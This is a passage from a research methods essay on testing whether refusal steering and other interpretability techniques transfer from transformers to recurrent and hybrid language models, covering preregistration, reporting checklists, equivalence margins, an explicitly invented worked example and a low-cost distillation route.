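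The fourth step should allow some adaptation. Trott compared nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, looking for attention heads that attend to the previous token. The heads appeared at about the same point in training, but their positions were less consistent. Even two transformers might therefore fail a test that required a technique to work at the same layer in both, so requiring this across architectures would be too strict. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* reports that steering at layer 20 preserved Mamba's score on an instruction-following test, while steering with equal strength at other layers noticeably lowered it.

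Bosco and Srinivasan provide a procedure that others could adopt as their list of allowed changes. Researchers choose the component and layers by how well a probe detects the behaviour there, keep the intervention's strength below the point at which the text becomes incoherent, and change nothing else.

Equal tuning and repeated seeds have to be paid for from the same budget. Training one of Allen-Zhu's 8B models on a trillion tokens took about 40,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $100,000. Allen-Zhu therefore trained each model at its two or three best learning rates and did not repeat seeds. This shows whether a conclusion holds in a second run, but not how much results vary by chance alone. At that price, training the 16 models per architecture from the earlier power calculation would cost $3.2 million for two architectures. Most groups will have to repeat only the post-training, so they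 won't be able to measure the variation between pretraining runs.

### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration means publishing a time-stamped plan before running the experiment, then reporting any departures from it. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, proposed lists of questions for such plans in language research. They also argued for registered reports, which *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes as putting the plan itself through peer review. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) cites the preregistration workshops held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021.

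Recent studies show that preregistration is practical in language model research. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) fixed its plan with a digital fingerprint before collecting data. If the researchers find a flaw later, they publish a new version and keep the original. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), an interpretability study, preregistered rules for interpreting several follow-up analyses, added the outcomes without editing the rules, and listed its deviations.

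Preregistration is weaker when the models already exist, because researchers can try the experiment privately before registering it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes confirming a result on the first suitable model released after the registration date. Its preregistered experiment tested seven combinations of prompts and settings that had produced effects known to be false with an existing model. Six of the seven did not produce the false effects with the next model.

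Transfer researchers could do the same with pairs. They would develop the test on Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, then register a rule for choosing the next pair. The rule might be to use the first transformer and hybrid from one developer that have between 5 and 10 billion parameters and the same documented training data. It should also include grounds for rejecting a pair, such as either model refusing fewer than 20% of harmful requests. The drawback is that researchers would have to wait, since developers seldom release such pairs.

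Reporting checklists are more common. The NeurIPS 2019 checklist, described in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), includes the ranges of settings that researchers searched. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist for machine learning in science, based on the consensus of 19 researchers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers whether developers preregistered an evaluation's design and what claim the evaluation is meant to support. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) recommends that researchers decide in advance how to treat invalid outputs, and it accepts "unmeasured" as an answer. That option would suit transfer tests well, because reporting variation between pretraining seeds as "unmeasured" is more informative than not mentioning it.

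These checklists cover machine-learning experiments in general. A transfer test should also report every known difference between the two models, the starting scores, the results of the positive controls, and the number of settings tried on each model. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for shared guidelines in interpretability. It argues that the guidelines can let each group set its own threshold for successful steering, provided the group does so before seeing the results. This is its reply to the objection that no single threshold can define success.

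### A worked example

In this invented example, a group has two 7B base models, a transformer and a hybrid, trained on the same data in the same order. The group wants to test whether architecture affects how well refusal steering transfers. Before starting, it decides that a transfer gap of less than 10 points would be too small to matter.

The developer's released chat models refuse 85% and 60% of harmful requests, but they had different post-training, so the group instead gives both base models the same post-training. On 2,000 harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks, the transformer refuses 52% and the hybrid 38%. The group adds refusal examples to the hybrid's training until it refuses 50%. On 2,000 new requests, the transformer refuses 51% and the hybrid 49%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 5 points, within the 6 points the plan allows. The models refuse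 3% and 4% of harmless requests.

The group then runs positive controls. Adding a large random vector garbles the transformer's text but leaves the hybrid's unchanged, because the hook is attached to a part of the hybrid that the fast code bypasses. After the group moves the hook, both models pass this check and agree with slow reference code. A written instruction to refuse harmful requests raises the refusal rates to 88% and 85%, so the hybrid can refuse more often and the scorer can detect it. A deliberately weakened steering vector raises the transformer's rate by 14 points, clearly less than the full vector.

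The plan allows six depths, two places (the residual stream and the output of the component that moves information between tokens) and five strengths, for a total of 60 configurations per model. It forbids new data and trained components. A configuration counts only if at least 95% of replies are coherent and refusals of harmless requests rise by no more than 5 points.

The group tries all 60 settings on each model, using 200 requests reserved for tuning. The transformer's best setting raises its refusal rate by 35 points. The same setting raises the hybrid's by only 13, but the hybrid's own best setting raises it by 29. The gap between the models is therefore 6 points when each uses its best setting, compared with 22 when both use the transformer's.

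The group then repeats the post-training with six new seeds per architecture. It keeps each architecture's best setting, recomputes the steering vector for each model, and tests the models on new requests.

| Gain in refusal rate (points) | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Run 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 33 | 28 | 35 | 30 | 27 | 33 | 31 |
| Hybrid | 27 | 22 | 29 | 21 | 26 | 25 | 25 |

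Both means are lower than the tuning results, because the best of 60 settings scored well partly by luck. The transfer gap is 6 points, with a standard error of 1.8. Its 95% interval runs from 2 to 10 points, so the gap is probably real. Its 90% interval, which the equivalence test uses, runs from 2.8 to 9.2 points. This is inside the 10-point margin, so the gap is too small to matter by the group's own standard. With a margin of 5 points, the same data would have been inconclusive, which is why the group had to choose the margin first.

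This conclusion covers only these two base models, because the group has one pretraining run of each. Suppose work on smaller models suggests the gain varies between pretraining runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. Including that variation raises the standard error to 7.3 and widens the 90% interval to between −6 and 18, so the result is inconclusive on the question of architecture.

The group can answer the other two questions more easily with the released hybrid. With the transformer's usual settings, steering raises the hybrid's refusal rate from 60% to 65%, so the technique barely works without retuning. After a search of 60 configurations, the rate reaches 84%, which shows that modest effort can make the technique useful on that model.

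### What each result allows researchers to conclude

In this table, "interval" means the 90% interval for the transfer gap, and "margin" means the equivalence test's margin, fixed in advance. Except where noted, the controls succeeded and the technique worked on the transformer.

| Pattern of results | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| A positive control fails on either model | Inconclusive until the researchers fix the fault |
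| The technique fails on the transformer too | Inconclusive, because there was no effect to transfer |
| The interval lies inside the margin and includes zero | The technique works about equally well on both models |
| The interval lies inside the margin but above zero | It works slightly less well on the new model, by too little to matter |
| The interval lies wholly above the margin | It works substantially less well on the new model |
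| The interval lies wholly below the margin's negative value | It works substantially better on the new model |
| The interval crosses either edge of the margin | Inconclusive about whether the gap matters |
| A large gap disappears after tuning | The settings failed to transfer, but the technique did transfer |
| A large gap disappears after matching the behaviour | The models differed in how strongly they had learned the behaviour |
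| The technique works on a hybrid, with no pure recurrent model tested | It works on that hybrid and may still depend on attention |

To extend a conclusion about the new model to its architecture, researchers need a matched pair of models and either repeated pretraining runs or the same result in several independent pairs.

Inconclusive results will be common, and researchers should not report them as successful transfer. Allen-Zhu argues that when two architectures score within a point of each other, the experiment often cannot distinguish them.

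An interval can also exclude zero and still cross the margin. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* describes such a case, in which a treatment is definitely worse than the standard one but may or may not be worse by enough to matter. In a transfer test, researchers could report that a gap exists but that its practical importance remains unknown.

### A version for groups that cannot pretrain models

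Using existing models takes the least compute. Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M are a reasonable small pair for testing probes, lenses and sparse autoencoders, and they share a tokenizer. Small studies of several seeds also take little compute. Trott ran the whole Pythia analysis on a 2022 laptop.

These models are too small for a realistic refusal test, but a group can convert a larger transformer into a recurrent model by distillation. In *RADLADS*, Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) first train each new recurrent block to imitate the attention block it replaces, then distil the whole model, and finally train it on longer texts. Converting a 7B model took about 7 hours on eight GPUs, or 58 GPU-hours. Six conversions with different seeds would take about 350 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the GPU time Allen-Zhu needed to pretrain one 8B model, though the types of GPU differ.

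Goldstein and colleagues also released converted versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so researchers could begin without training anything. One version kept 92.4% of the original's above-chance score on MMLU. But converted models do worse on complex tasks with long texts, and one made from a reasoning model gained less than the original did from writing longer answers. The conversion used ordinary web text, which may weaken refusals, so researchers should measure the refusal rate again before steering. Other recurrent designs may be harder to convert. *Attention to Mamba* (2026) reports that direct conversion to Mamba often loses much of the original model's performance, and uses linear attention as an intermediate stage.

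If the converted model is a hybrid, the group needs one more positive control, to confirm that the model uses its recurrent part at all. In *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025) examined models that combine linear attention with ordinary attention over a 64-token window. They switched off each part in a converted Mistral 7B and averaged its scores on six benchmarks.

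| Parts switched on | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original Mistral 7B | 68.3 |
| Window and linear attention | 65.5 |
| Window only | 65.6 |
| Linear attention only | 34.8 |
| Neither | 34.4 |

The linear part contributed almost nothing. If steering worked on this model, we would learn little about recurrence, because the model was relying on ordinary attention. Benfeghoul and colleagues reduced this problem by randomly switching off the attention window during training, which forced the model to use both parts. A purely recurrent conversion, like those of Goldstein and colleagues, avoids this problem.

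A low-cost test of refusal steering could then proceed as follows:

1. Measure refusal rates in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its recurrent conversion, and adjust them with a little extra training if they differ by more than 6 points.
2. Run the software checks and the weakened-vector control.
3. Publish the plan, then search the same 60 configurations on both models.
4. Test the chosen settings on new requests, using several conversions with different seeds.
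5. Repeat the test on the Olmo pair, whose hybrid was trained from scratch.

The Qwen comparison tests whether steering still works after attention is removed from a trained transformer, but not whether it would work on a recurrent model trained from scratch. The Olmo pair partly addresses that second question, although its hybrid still has attention. If steering worked well on both, the group could reasonably recommend trying it on new recurrent and hybrid models, with a fresh search for settings each time. If it worked on only one, the group would need to test another pair before attributing the failure to the architecture.
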